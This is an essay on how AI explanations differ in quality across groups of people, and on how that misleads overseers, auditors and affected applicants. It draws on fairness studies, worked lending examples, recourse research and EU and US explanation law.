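A SHAP chart is usually an image, so screen readers, which read text aloud to blind people, can't convey it unless somebody has added a description. In *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 79 studies and found that most explanations were visual and that evaluations rarely included disabled people. *The Perceptual Gap* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of research on explanations includes any test with users, and that work on sensory disabilities is rarer still.

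In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), participants often blamed themselves when an AI system failed. That makes a missing explanation more harmful, because people who think they made the mistake have little reason to question the system. The participants valued conversational explanations, which let them ask follow-up questions.

Peixoto and colleagues also developed prototypes and found that people who did not use vision understood simplified explanations better than detailed ones, though they call this finding preliminary. Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment that gives blind and sighted people the same explanation in three forms (a chart, a text and a conversation) and tests what each group understands.

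### Who takes part in the studies

Many of these questions remain open because the affected readers are missing from the samples. Of the 206 studies that Peters and Carman reviewed, 99 did not report the participants' country or region. In 87 of the other 107, all participants came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Even so, the conclusions in 63 of those 87 studies were about "users", "people" or "humans" in general.

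Studies also include few older people. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how well people understood explanations of credit decisions, 25 of the 316 participants were 60 or older. If each person answered one question, a study with these numbers would miss a true gap of 20 percentage points between older and younger participants' rates of correct answers about half the time. Only two of the 316 participants said they knew nothing about AI.

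Recruitment rules also exclude some groups from studies. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 people predicted a model's decisions from heat maps. The study accepted only residents of Britain or the United States with a bachelor's degree, and it excluded anyone who twice failed a test of whether they had understood the instructions. Such tests reduce the noise from careless answers, but they also remove people who tried and found the material too hard, so the results may overstate how well heat maps work for the public.

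*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds that most studies recruit non-experts, and few report everything needed to compare their participants, such as their knowledge of the subject, of AI and of data analysis. The survey suggests that this may be why studies of the same explanation style contradict each other. It recommends repeating existing experiments with different groups of readers.

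### Explanations adapted to the reader

An obvious way to serve readers with different needs is to give them different explanations. Workers interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (2026) said the same explanation could slow experts down and give trainees too little guidance. One participant designed a separate version for each group.

Language models make such versions easy to produce, but it is uncertain how well the models adapt to each audience. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), a language model wrote explanations of task plans for AI experts, subject experts and non-experts. Readers then tried to tell which audience each text was for. In a construction example, they correctly identified the audience for 55% of the texts written for subject experts, 44% of those for AI experts and 37% of those for non-experts. If most readers can't tell that a text is meant for non-experts, it is probably still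 too technical.

Adapting an explanation during a conversation is also difficult. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025), researchers instructed a language model to adjust to each person's understanding. They analysed 14 conversations in which people signalled that they had not understood. On two topics, sleep and black holes, the density of information in the model's explanations hardly changed afterwards.

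People can perform worse with the explanation format they prefer. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), people preferred explanations in words but made more mistakes in a row with them than with decision trees. The study therefore tested a method that accounts for both preference and performance.

Giving everyone the same message can sometimes narrow a gap between groups. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) studied warnings about the risks of AI health advice. The warnings brought people with low AI literacy closer to those with high literacy in both trust and confidence about when to trust. Three of the study's ten interaction tests were significant, but only the one for literacy and confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The study measured feelings, so it doesn't show whether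 people with low literacy became better at spotting bad advice.

Adapted explanations can also leave out important information. Suppose a bank shows its experts all the features and its other staff only the top two. For the earlier applicant, who was rejected for seven small reasons, the short list would wrongly imply an approval. Staff given the short list would find it easier to read but learn less from it, and they might well rate it higher than the full list if they saw both.

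A fair test would randomly assign readers within each group to the standard or adapted version and ask everyone the same questions, including some about details the adapted version omits. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) shows that large experiments of this kind are feasible. It randomly assigned 4,563 people to original or simplified texts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and tested their comprehension with multiple-choice questions. The texts were not explanations of AI decisions, but the same design could show whether simpler explanations close the gap in understanding between groups or only make it less noticeable.

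## How unequal explanations mislead overseers

Overseers are people who have to act on a model's explanations. Auditors decide whether a bank may use a model at all, while loan officers and doctors decide whether to follow a model's advice about one person. Unequal explanations can mislead an auditor about how the model treats two groups, and can lead a loan officer or doctor to trust the model too much or too little for one of the groups.

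### Judging a model's fairness from a surrogate

Suppose an auditor can't get the bank's decisions but has a surrogate that imitates them. She runs it on a set of applicants and counts how many men and women it approves. Balagopalan and colleagues prove how far the resulting parity gap is from the model's own. The first step is to write the surrogate's output for a person as the black box's output plus an error:

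g(x) = f(x) + e(x)

The error is positive when the surrogate is more favourable than the model. Averaging both sides over the men, doing the same over the women and subtracting gives

Surrogate's gap − model's gap = mean error for men − mean error for women

where each gap is the men's approval rate minus the women's. Balagopalan and colleagues present the result for surrogates that imitate the black box closely, but the algebra holds for any surrogate, good or bad. They also checked it on real data and found a correlation of exactly 1, as the algebra requires.

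In this example, the model favours men by 20 points, but the surrogate shows an advantage of only 5:

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Surrogate approves | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| Mean error | −5 points | +10 points | −15 points |

The difference could change the auditor's verdict. US anti-discrimination law treats an approval rate for one group that is less than 80% of the other's as evidence of adverse impact, according to *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023). The ratio is 67% for the model and 91% for the surrogate, so the surrogate passes a test that the model fails.

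A surrogate can mislead overseers about the model's parity gap even when it agrees with the model equally often in both groups. Suppose it matches the model's decisions for 90% of the men and 90% of the women, so there is no fidelity gap. The parity gap it shows still depends on how it decides the other 10% of cases in each group.

| Errors for men | Errors for women | Men approved | Women approved | Gap shown |
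|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rejections | All approvals | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Half and half | Half and half | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| All rejections | All rejections | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| All approvals | All rejections | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

When the errors in the two groups go in opposite directions, the apparent gap changes by 20 points, so it can vanish or double even though agreement is 90% for both sexes in every row.

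An auditor can't correct for this directly, because calculating the mean errors requires the model's decisions, and if she had those she wouldn't need the surrogate. But if the bank reports the surrogate's agreement rate for each group, she can work out a range for the true gap. The mean error in a group can't be larger than the share of decisions on which the surrogate and model disagree, so the apparent and true gaps can differ by at most the sum of the two groups' disagreement rates. If agreement is 90% in both groups and the apparent gap is 5 points in favour of men, the true gap could be anywhere from 25 points in favour of men to 15 points in favour of women. With 98% agreement, the range narrows to between 1 and 9 points in favour of men.

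### How large the misstatement is in practice

Researchers say that a surrogate preserves fairness when it has the same fairness properties as the black box. The theorem shows that a surrogate preserves demographic parity exactly when the groups' mean errors are equal. The mean error is a poor measure of how well an explanation fits individuals, but it is the right measure for an auditor who wants to know the parity gap.

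Balagopalan and colleagues report differences in mean error between groups for 24 combinations of dataset, black box and surrogate, ranging from 0.1 to 4.9 points (for the law students, the difference is an average over pairs of racial groups). The neural network trained on the Adult income data has a parity gap of 16.1 points between men and women. The difference in mean error between the sexes is 0.8 points for LIME, 0.5 for the decision tree and 0.3 for the additive model. An auditor who used any of these surrogates to compare average outputs would have come close to the network's actual parity gap, even though LIME's agreement with the network differed by 20.6 points between men and women.

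However, the LIME figure concerns average scores, and an auditor who counts yes-or-no decisions could get a very different result. The network predicts a high income for about 25% of men and 9% of women. LIME's decision differs from the network's for at least one man in five. If LIME predicts a low income for most of these men, its decisions would show little or no advantage for men.

Small errors can also matter when the true gap is small. On the intensive-care data, the logistic regression has a parity gap of 1.4 points between the sexes, and the tree that imitates it has mean errors that differ by 1.9 points between them. The paper does not give the direction of this difference, so the tree could show a gap of about 3.3 points, or one of about 0.5 points in the opposite direction. An auditor should not use the tree to decide which sex the model favours.

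A surrogate that preserves demographic parity may still misreport other kinds of fairness, such as equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay. Suppose 50 out of 100 women would repay. The model approves 40 of these 50 and 10 of the others, while the surrogate approves 30 of the 50 and 20 of the others. Both approve half of the women, but the model approves 80% of those who would repay and the surrogate approves 60%. If both approve 80% of the men who would repay, the auditor sees a gap of 20 points that the model does not have. Balagopalan and colleagues note that similar theorems hold for measures like equal opportunity, with the errors averaged only over the people the measure covers.

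People can also make explanations misleading on purpose, which is one reason Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc explanations can't certify a model as fair.

### From a poor explanation to a wrong decision

For someone who decides single cases, a gap in explanation quality leads to worse outcomes for a group only if each step in a chain holds:

1. The explanations describe the model less accurately for one group.
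2. The overseer therefore relies on the model differently for that group, and accepts more of its wrong advice or rejects more of its right advice.
3. The group ends up with more wrong decisions.

The doctor example by Dai and colleagues is hypothetical, so it shows how the chain could work and leaves open how often it does.

The second step is difficult to measure because an explanation can improve decisions without helping anyone spot an error. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, point out that accuracy may rise merely because people follow an accurate system more often. Let a be the share of cases in which the model is right. If an explanation raises acceptance of all advice by x, whether the advice is right or wrong, then

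Change in share of correct decisions = x × a − x × (1 − a) = x × (2a − 1)

Suppose a model is right for 80% of men and 60% of women, and explanations make doctors accept its advice 10 points more often for both groups. Correct decisions rise by 6 points for men and 2 points for women. The doctors are no better at judging the model, and the gap between the sexes has grown by 4 points. This can happen even if the explanations are equally good for both groups.

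### The simulated admissions officer

Balagopalan and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the effect of unequal fidelity. In it, a law school admissions officer uses a model that predicts whether applicants will pass the bar exam. The officer gets an explanation with each prediction but doesn't know the applicant's sex. Men and women pass at equal rates in the data, so less accurate decisions for one sex would put that sex at a disadvantage.

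The simulation sets the officer's chance of making the right decision according to whether the model is right and whether the explanation is good:

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 92.8% | 90% |
| Model wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

On average, 85% of the explanations were good. The researchers varied how far the worse-explained sex fell below this average, from 0 to 15 percentage points. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger gaps in the accuracy of the officer's decisions. The researchers estimate that unequal explanations would cause over 200 wrong decisions about the 60,000 people who apply to US law schools in a typical year.

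That is about one applicant in 300. The parameters in the table also give a figure of this size. Suppose half of the applicants are women and the model is right about 95% of applicants, roughly the accuracy it would get by predicting that everyone passes. At the largest gap, one sex gets good explanations 70% of the time and the other 100%. The officer then decides correctly for 90.7% of the first group and 91.4% of the second, a difference of about 227 people between two groups of 30,000.

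Unequal explanations would shift errors from the sex with better explanations to the other, without changing the total. With these parameters, the officer would make about 5,400 wrong decisions whether or not the explanations were equally good for men and women.

Balagopalan and colleagues took the estimate's two figures for good explanations from an experiment in which people used LIME explanations to judge the sentiment of beer reviews. They assumed the two figures for poor explanations. They acknowledge that their assumptions are strong and that studies with real users are needed.

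One of the assumptions also excludes the harm in the doctor example. The simulation assumes that a poor explanation exposes the model's error, so when the model is wrong, the officer is right slightly more often with a poor explanation (68%) than with a good one (65%). The doctors do worse with a poor explanation because it hides the error. If the officer were instead right only 50% of the time when the model is wrong and the explanation poor, and the model were right for only 70% of applicants, the same fidelity gap would produce a difference of about 1.9 points between the sexes, more than twice the original 0.76. The simulation therefore shows that the effect can be small under one set of assumptions, but it doesn't establish its size for real overseers.

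### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

To benefit from good explanations, overseers must accept right advice and reject wrong advice more often. Many experiments have failed to find this improvement. *In Search of Verifiability*, a 2023 review, concludes that explanations often fail to produce appropriate reliance and sometimes make reliance less appropriate, although they can increase people's confidence in their decisions.

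Two experiments from November 2026 give similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of the explanations on acceptance did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so they seem to have made people somewhat more willing to follow the system in general.

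*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation with no explanation in an experiment with roughly 200 people. One kind gave reasons for the system's verdict, and the other dealt with its uncertainty. Participants followed correct advice more often than wrong advice, but neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often they followed wrong advice (p = 0.31). Even so, they reported using the explanations in their decisions.

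If overseers seldom use even good explanations to catch errors, poor explanations harm a group less than the doctor example implies. But explanations can still change how often people follow a model, so groups can be treated differently if their explanations appear to show different things.

Schoeffer and colleagues demonstrated this with 600 laypeople. Participants read 14 short biographies and judged whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with the help of an AI system. One group saw only the system's recommendations. The other two also saw the words that mattered most to each recommendation, highlighted by LIME. One of these groups saw words relevant to the job, such as "research", and the other saw words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "wife". The researchers had trained two models on separate vocabularies and chosen biographies on which both gave the same recommendation,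 so only the explanations differed.

The system was right about 8 of the 14 people. All six errors followed stereotypes. It mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors. Participants were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words. These differences were not significant, and all three were close to the system's own 57.1%.

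*When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary by Gallaga published by the University of Texas, reports that participants who saw gendered words in the explanations were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the system than those who saw job-related words. They rated the system as less fair and often overrode it in ways that went against gender stereotypes, for example by judging more women to be professors. But they were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

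Such overrides can make errors more equal without making them rarer. Suppose a participant follows the system except for two women it calls teachers, whom the participant calls professors. Only one of them really is a professor, so one override corrects an error and the other creates one, and the participant is still right about 8 of the 14 people. The share of professors wrongly called teachers falls from 75% to 50% for women and stays at 0% for men. The share of teachers wrongly called professors rises from 0% to 33% for women and stays at 75% for men. Both gaps between women and men shrink, even though the participant can't tell which of the two women is the professor.

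Schoeffer and colleagues found that explanations highlighting gendered words reduced the differences in error rates between men and women, while those highlighting job-related words increased them. This indirectly supports the second step of the chain, because people relied differently on the same advice when the stated reasons looked respectable. An inaccurate explanation that listed respectable reasons for only one group could have the same effect on that group. The experiment did not test this, because it used simple models that LIME could describe faithfully.

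### Whether explanations help people notice discrimination

An overseer may care more about a pattern of discrimination than about single errors. In 2019, Dodge and colleagues found that some styles of explanation may be better at exposing unfairness in the model as a whole, and others at exposing unequal treatment of particular cases. Later experiments also examined what people decide after noticing the unfairness.

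Goyal and colleagues asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. A deliberately biased model advised them, predicting timely repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. In some conditions the model used the applicant's gender directly, and in others it used the applicant's university, which could reveal gender because some universities were women's colleges. About 60% of participants saw a chart of how much each feature had influenced the prediction.

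The chart helped people notice the bias when it listed gender, but not when it listed the university. But in both cases, people who saw the chart accepted fewer women than people who did not, and their decisions became less equal. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise unfair predictions instead of challenging them. They also describe an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which explanations led to less fair decisions even after participants had stopped seeing the model's advice.

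Accuracy rose with the chart, but the researchers estimated it from data in which they had assigned genders so that women repaid late more often. Anyone who followed the biased model more closely would therefore seem more accurate.

After the first ten applicants, the researchers told participants that the model was biased. In some conditions, they also revealed which universities were associated with women. The disclosure made people who did not see the chart more aware of the indirect bias, but it did not make their decisions significantly more equal. People who saw the chart accepted more women after the disclosure, and their decisions became fairer where the bias was indirect. Because the disclosure always came between the first and second set of applicants, practice may account for part of the change. The disclosure also drew attention to fairness, which participants may have taken as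 a hint about what the researchers wanted.

Accurate information can also distract people from discrimination. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone passes would be right 94.8% of the time. The researchers showed 83 people the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw little besides the candidate's profile and the prediction, a second also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw charts and similar candidates as well. All the added information was correct, but none of it revealed how the model worked.

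People who saw all the information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When they made a mistake, they had followed the model in 89.3% of cases, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. They also trusted the model more than the group with the least information did. In that least-informed group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody in the study worked out exactly what the model did.

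The sample is small, and three of the four questions about fairness showed no significant difference between the groups. The effects on agreement and trust are better supported. They show that checking whether each statement in an explanation is true is not enough, because true statements can leave out the only features that matter. If a bank's explanations left out those features for one group of applicants, an overseer could miss discrimination against that group.

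### A chart that warns of bias

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a more direct approach, which was to show people a chart of how biased the AI was. In the study, 48 laypeople in the United States granted or denied parole to fictional candidates. Each participant made decisions without help, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus the chart, in varying order. The advice was right half the time, and a random-number generator supplied the bias shown in the chart.

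Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, because the differences in each participant's accuracy between men and women, and between Black and white candidates, were smallest with the chart. But they used absolute differences, which are larger by chance when there are fewer decisions, and participants made 8 decisions without help, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart.

The next table compares the differences in the study with the average difference expected by chance for a participant who treats both groups identically and is right 60% of the time. All differences are in percentage points.

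| Condition | Decisions | Expected by chance | Observed by sex | Observed by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 8 | 27 | 24.5 | 26.6 |
| AI advice | 16 | 19 | 17.2 | 16.7 |
| AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 14 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

Chance alone would produce the whole decline. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation beforehand and found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but this is hard to reconcile with the calculation. Overall accuracy was also about 60% in all three conditions. The study is therefore not good evidence that warnings about bias make decisions fairer. Giving participants the same number of decisions in each condition would remove the problem.

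### Experiments that vary explanation quality by group

There seems to be no experiment in which real overseers received good explanations for one group of people and poor ones for another. Researchers who studied professionals have tested other things. Kalff and Simbeck, for example, compared styles of explanation but did not make the explanations less accurate for some applicants than for others.

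The closest design comes from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Doctors chose insulin doses in ten cases, first alone, then with a dose suggested by an AI system, and finally with an explanation as well. Without telling the doctors, the researchers had made the explanations faulty by shuffling which features went with which contributions. This design can test whether doctors rely on an explanation regardless of its quality, but not whether unequal quality harms one group of patients, because the explanations were faulty in all ten cases.

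The design could be extended to test for such harm. Half of the doctors would get accurate explanations for women and faulty ones for men, and the other half would get the reverse. Each patient's case and the AI's advice would stay the same, so any prejudice the doctors already had would affect both halves equally. The main obstacle is the number of decisions needed. In the admissions simulation, a good explanation raises accuracy from 90% to 92.8% when the model is right. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, researchers would need about 1,560 decisions with each kind of explanation, which would take more than 300 doctors judging ten cases each.

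## What affected people receive and what the law requires

Loan officers and auditors use explanations to judge a model. A rejected applicant wants to know whether the bank made a mistake and what she could change to get the loan. Researchers call that change recourse. A common way to offer it is a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the loan if you had owed $4,000 less". Software finds one by searching for a file that the model would approve and that differs from hers as little as possible:

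x* = the x′ that minimises cost(x, x′), provided that f(x′) ≥ cut-off

Here x is her current file, x′ is a changed version of it, f is the model, and the cost function measures how hard the change would be for her.

### An unequal burden and unequally good advice

Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least 600 points. Rejected applicants average 580 points in group A and 540 in group B, and every $1,000 of debt repaid adds 5 points (all figures are invented). The average rejected applicant in group A is 20 points short and has to repay $4,000, while the average in group B is 60 points short and has to repay $12,000. If the bank tells both applicants this, the one in group B has to repay three times as much, but the two explanations are equally good. Any complaint would concern the model or the differences in people's finances. If the bank instead told the group B applicant to repay $4,000,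 the advice would look equal, but following it would bring the applicant to only 560 points, still too few for a loan.

The advice itself can also be worse for one group. Suppose the bank searches for counterfactuals using a surrogate instead of the model, and the surrogate wrongly adds 7.5 points per $1,000 for members of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score when rejected | 580 | 540 |
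| Accurate advice | repay $4,000 | repay $12,000 |
| Score after following accurate advice | 600 | 600 |
| Surrogate's advice | repay $4,000 | repay $8,000 |
| Score after following the surrogate's advice | 600 | 580 |

Members of group B who follow the surrogate's advice repay $8,000 and still get no loan. But the surrogate also halves the difference between the groups' advised repayments, from $8,000 to $4,000, so an auditor who compared only those amounts would prefer its advice to accurate advice.

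### Whether the advice works when people follow it

A direct test is to enter the advised changes in each person's file, run the model again and count the approvals:

Validity = people the model approves after the advised changes / people who received advice

A difference in validity between groups corresponds to a fidelity gap. If the software searches the black box directly, everyone's advice is valid on the day the bank gives it, so only the burden can differ between groups at that point.

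The advice may no longer work by the time people have followed it. Suppose applicants in both groups can repay $1,000 a month, and each month there is a 2% chance that the bank changes its model in a way that makes the advice stop working. Applicants in group A need four months and succeed 92% of the time, while those in group B need twelve months and succeed 78% of the time. The larger burden on group B makes the advice less reliable for them, although it was accurate for both groups at the start.

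The bank could advise people to aim above the cut-off, so that the advice still works if the model changes slightly. With a target of 620 points, the repayments rise to $8,000 and $16,000. The difference is still $8,000, but group B now pays twice as much as group A instead of three times as much. Whether the safer advice is also fairer therefore depends on whether fairness is measured by the difference or the ratio. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) studies how robustness and fairness are related, and how the choice of model could reduce the conflict between them.

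Advice is also useless to people who can't make the change it recommends. A parent who looks after small children, for example, may be unable to work longer hours. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) examines this problem with a partly artificial loan dataset. In one scenario, each person could change only two features, and which two were likely depended on the person's group. When these limits varied with race, they were enough on their own to create gaps between groups in how much effort the advice required and how plausible it was. The researchers chose the limits, so the result shows how such gaps can arise but not how common they are. An audit that assumes everyone can change the same features could miss such a gap.

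Nobody appears to have followed real applicants from different groups to see how many get a loan after doing what the bank advised. Such a study would also identify people who misread the advice or received a garbled version from a language model.

### What studies of recourse gaps have found

Researchers disagree about which differences in recourse are unfair. According to *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Gupta and colleagues want recourse to take equal effort across groups, while Perello and colleagues count only the extra effort required when advice must be plausible and limited to a few changes. Barrainkua and colleagues argue that recourse gaps should be studied together with differences in predictions, since both add to a group's burden. Yetukuri and colleagues consider more than effort, and recommend steering people towards successful members of their own group.

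These measures can give opposite results. Suppose the bank in the example rejects 10% of group A and 40% of group B. Suppose also that limiting the advice to a few plausible changes raises the average cost to $5,000 for group A and $12,500 for group B.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost among rejected applicants | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Additional cost of short, plausible advice | $1,000 | $500 |
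| Average cost over all applicants, including approved ones | $400 | $4,800 |

The measure in the last row is one simple way to combine rejections with recourse. It avoids a flaw in the first row's measure, which can improve when the bank treats a group worse. If the bank already rejects 100 members of group B who are each 60 points short, and then starts to reject another 100 who are each 10 points short, the group's average shortfall drops from 60 points to 35. The gap between that average and group A's average of 20 shrinks from 40 points to 15, even though the bank now rejects twice as many members of group B.

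*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) compares earlier work and notes that some measures also consider who would have repaid the loan. If a model wrongly rejects a reliable borrower, asking her to repay $12,000 before she can get a loan burdens her because of the model's mistake, while the same request may be reasonable for someone who would have defaulted.

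The most recent results concern what causes the gaps. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) compares logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees) on five credit datasets. It measures how far people's features have to move, how many have to change and whether the changes are minimal. The gaps did not differ substantially between the three kinds of model. The paper concludes that recourse gaps come mainly from what the software minimises and which changes it allows when it searches for counterfactuals.

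That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison of models is weak evidence for it. With five datasets, the paper's statistical test could detect a difference only if the kinds of model ranked in a fairly consistent order on nearly all of them. The paper also records a gap as zero whenever recourse is easier for the disadvantaged group. Gaps of +4 and −4 then become 4 and 0, which average 2 instead of 0. This can also hide real differences between models.

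An audit of a model's predictions can miss gaps in recourse between groups, so recourse needs its own audit. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found such gaps even where models predicted about equally well for the groups.

### Readable rules for some people and a black box for others

Jabbar Zare and colleagues themselves studied a more basic inequality, in which some people get a decision they can read and others don't. It arises in hybrid models, which decide some cases with simple rules and send the rest to a black box. One such model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend:

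- If the defendant has no prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than five prior crimes and is between 24 and 30, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has one to three prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no.
- Otherwise, use a random forest.

A 35-year-old with no prior crimes can read the exact reason for the prediction, but a 22-year-old can't, whatever their record, because none of the rules covers anyone under 24.

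Jabbar Zare and colleagues call the share of a group that the rules cover its interpretability coverage. Their measure of unequal access is

Interpretability coverage disparity = highest coverage of any group − lowest coverage of any group

If the rules decide the cases of 70% of men and 40% of women, the disparity is 30 percentage points. The disparity doesn't depend on the model's predictions, so it can be large even if the model approves both groups equally often.

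Unequal coverage also produces a fidelity gap. A rule is its own explanation, so its fidelity is 100%. If post-hoc explanations of the black box had a fidelity of 85% for both sexes, average fidelity would be 95.5% for men and 91% for women.

The researchers trained about 10,000 models with each of four methods and kept those that were nearly as accurate as the best. They used COMPAS (defendants), Adult (incomes) and a US employment dataset with 208,358 records, and compared groups by age, gender and race. They found substantial disparities in nearly all settings. In several cases the disparity approached 100 points, meaning the rules covered almost everyone in one group and almost no one in another. With one of the methods on COMPAS, the rules generally covered a smaller share of African-American defendants than of defendants in the other racial groups.

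Disparities were usually largest when the rules decided between 25% and 75% of all cases. Jabbar Zare and colleagues attribute this to the mixing of the two components, but part of the pattern follows from arithmetic. If two groups are the same size, rules that cover 10% of all people can cover at most 20% of one group and none of the other, so the disparity can't exceed 20 percentage points, whereas at 50% coverage it can reach 100.

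Individuals can be unlucky too. The researchers checked how often each person fell under a rule across models of similar accuracy:

Arbitrariness = 1 − 2 × |share of models in which a rule covers the person − ½|

The value is 0 if all the models treat a person the same way and 1 if half of them cover that person. Many people had high values when the rules covered a moderate share of cases. For these people, getting a readable decision depended largely on which of several equally good models the developer happened to keep.

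The same variety means a large disparity is often avoidable. When the researchers limited the disparity to 5 points during training, the disparity on new data also fell, and accuracy hardly changed. The limit had no clear effect on arbitrariness.

More coverage may not always be an advantage. A simple rule may be wrong more often than the black box, and people may understand it no better. Jabbar Zare and colleagues leave the question of understanding to future user studies.

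### The EU AI Act

Article 13 is one of two articles in the European Union's AI Act that deal with explanations. It covers what the developer of a high-risk system must tell the "deployer", such as a bank or an employer. The deployer must be able to interpret the system's output, and the instructions must include, when appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people. This directly helps a loan officer who uses the system, but Article 13 doesn't require anyone to give the applicant an explanation.

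Article 13 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The earlier date covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, which the leasing industry federation Leaseurope notes is high-risk.

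*Article 86* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk, gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, so a bank can't avoid it by having a loan officer sign the rejection.

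The right does not oblige the bank to tell the applicant what she could change. It covers only Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure. A patient whose doctor relied on a diagnostic system may therefore have no such right if the system is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so the article applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms that date. But it is unclear whether the right has any practical effect yet. An applicant could argue that it does because Annex III lists credit scoring. The bank could reply that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, as *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains. On the bank's reading, no system is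 legally high-risk before December 2027.

Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems from before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly after it. Read literally, this limit also covers Article 86, so a private bank that keeps its present model might not owe any explanations under the Act. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

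### Data protection law and US credit notices

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people subject to automated decisions the right to request "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h). The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) recounts that in this case an algorithm had judged a woman too financially unreliable for a phone contract, and the company refused to explain the result, partly to protect its trade secrets.

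The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. The word "actually" matters because a bank that takes its counterfactuals from a low-fidelity surrogate model describes a procedure it did not apply.

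BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues that the same standard should govern Article 86, because both rights are meant to let people challenge decisions. This is an advocate's position, not a ruling. BEUC also notes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR already provides an explanation. It would therefore matter mostly for decisions in which a human plays a real part, since the GDPR right is aimed at automated ones.

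In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle rejected credit applicants to the specific principal reasons for the decision. A lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The rule's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a lawful notice may list "income" and "debts" without giving the applicant any usable advice.

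The commentary also discourages listing more than four reasons, so a notice that follows it would leave out at least three of the seven small reasons for rejecting the applicant described earlier.

Lenders can choose how to identify the reasons. Under the commentary, they can compare an applicant's scores with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 40 points for income and 30 for debts. If all applicants average 60 and 45, her shortfalls are 20 and 15, and income comes first. If those who just passed average 45 and 40, her shortfalls are 5 and 10, and debts come first. Both lists can be correct, but the first could lead her to work on her income and the second on her debts. The choice of reference point in SHAP can have the same effect.

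### Whether explanations have to be equally good

None of these provisions expressly requires a bank to explain its decisions equally well to all groups, and this omission can be read in two ways.

On the narrow reading, each person has a right to an adequate explanation, and differences between groups matter legally only under the prohibition of discrimination. Article 86 and the GDPR set a minimum for each individual. If the explanations for both men and women meet that minimum, giving men better ones breaches neither law. The instructions required by Article 13 do cover specific groups, but they concern the system's performance for those groups rather than the quality of its explanations.

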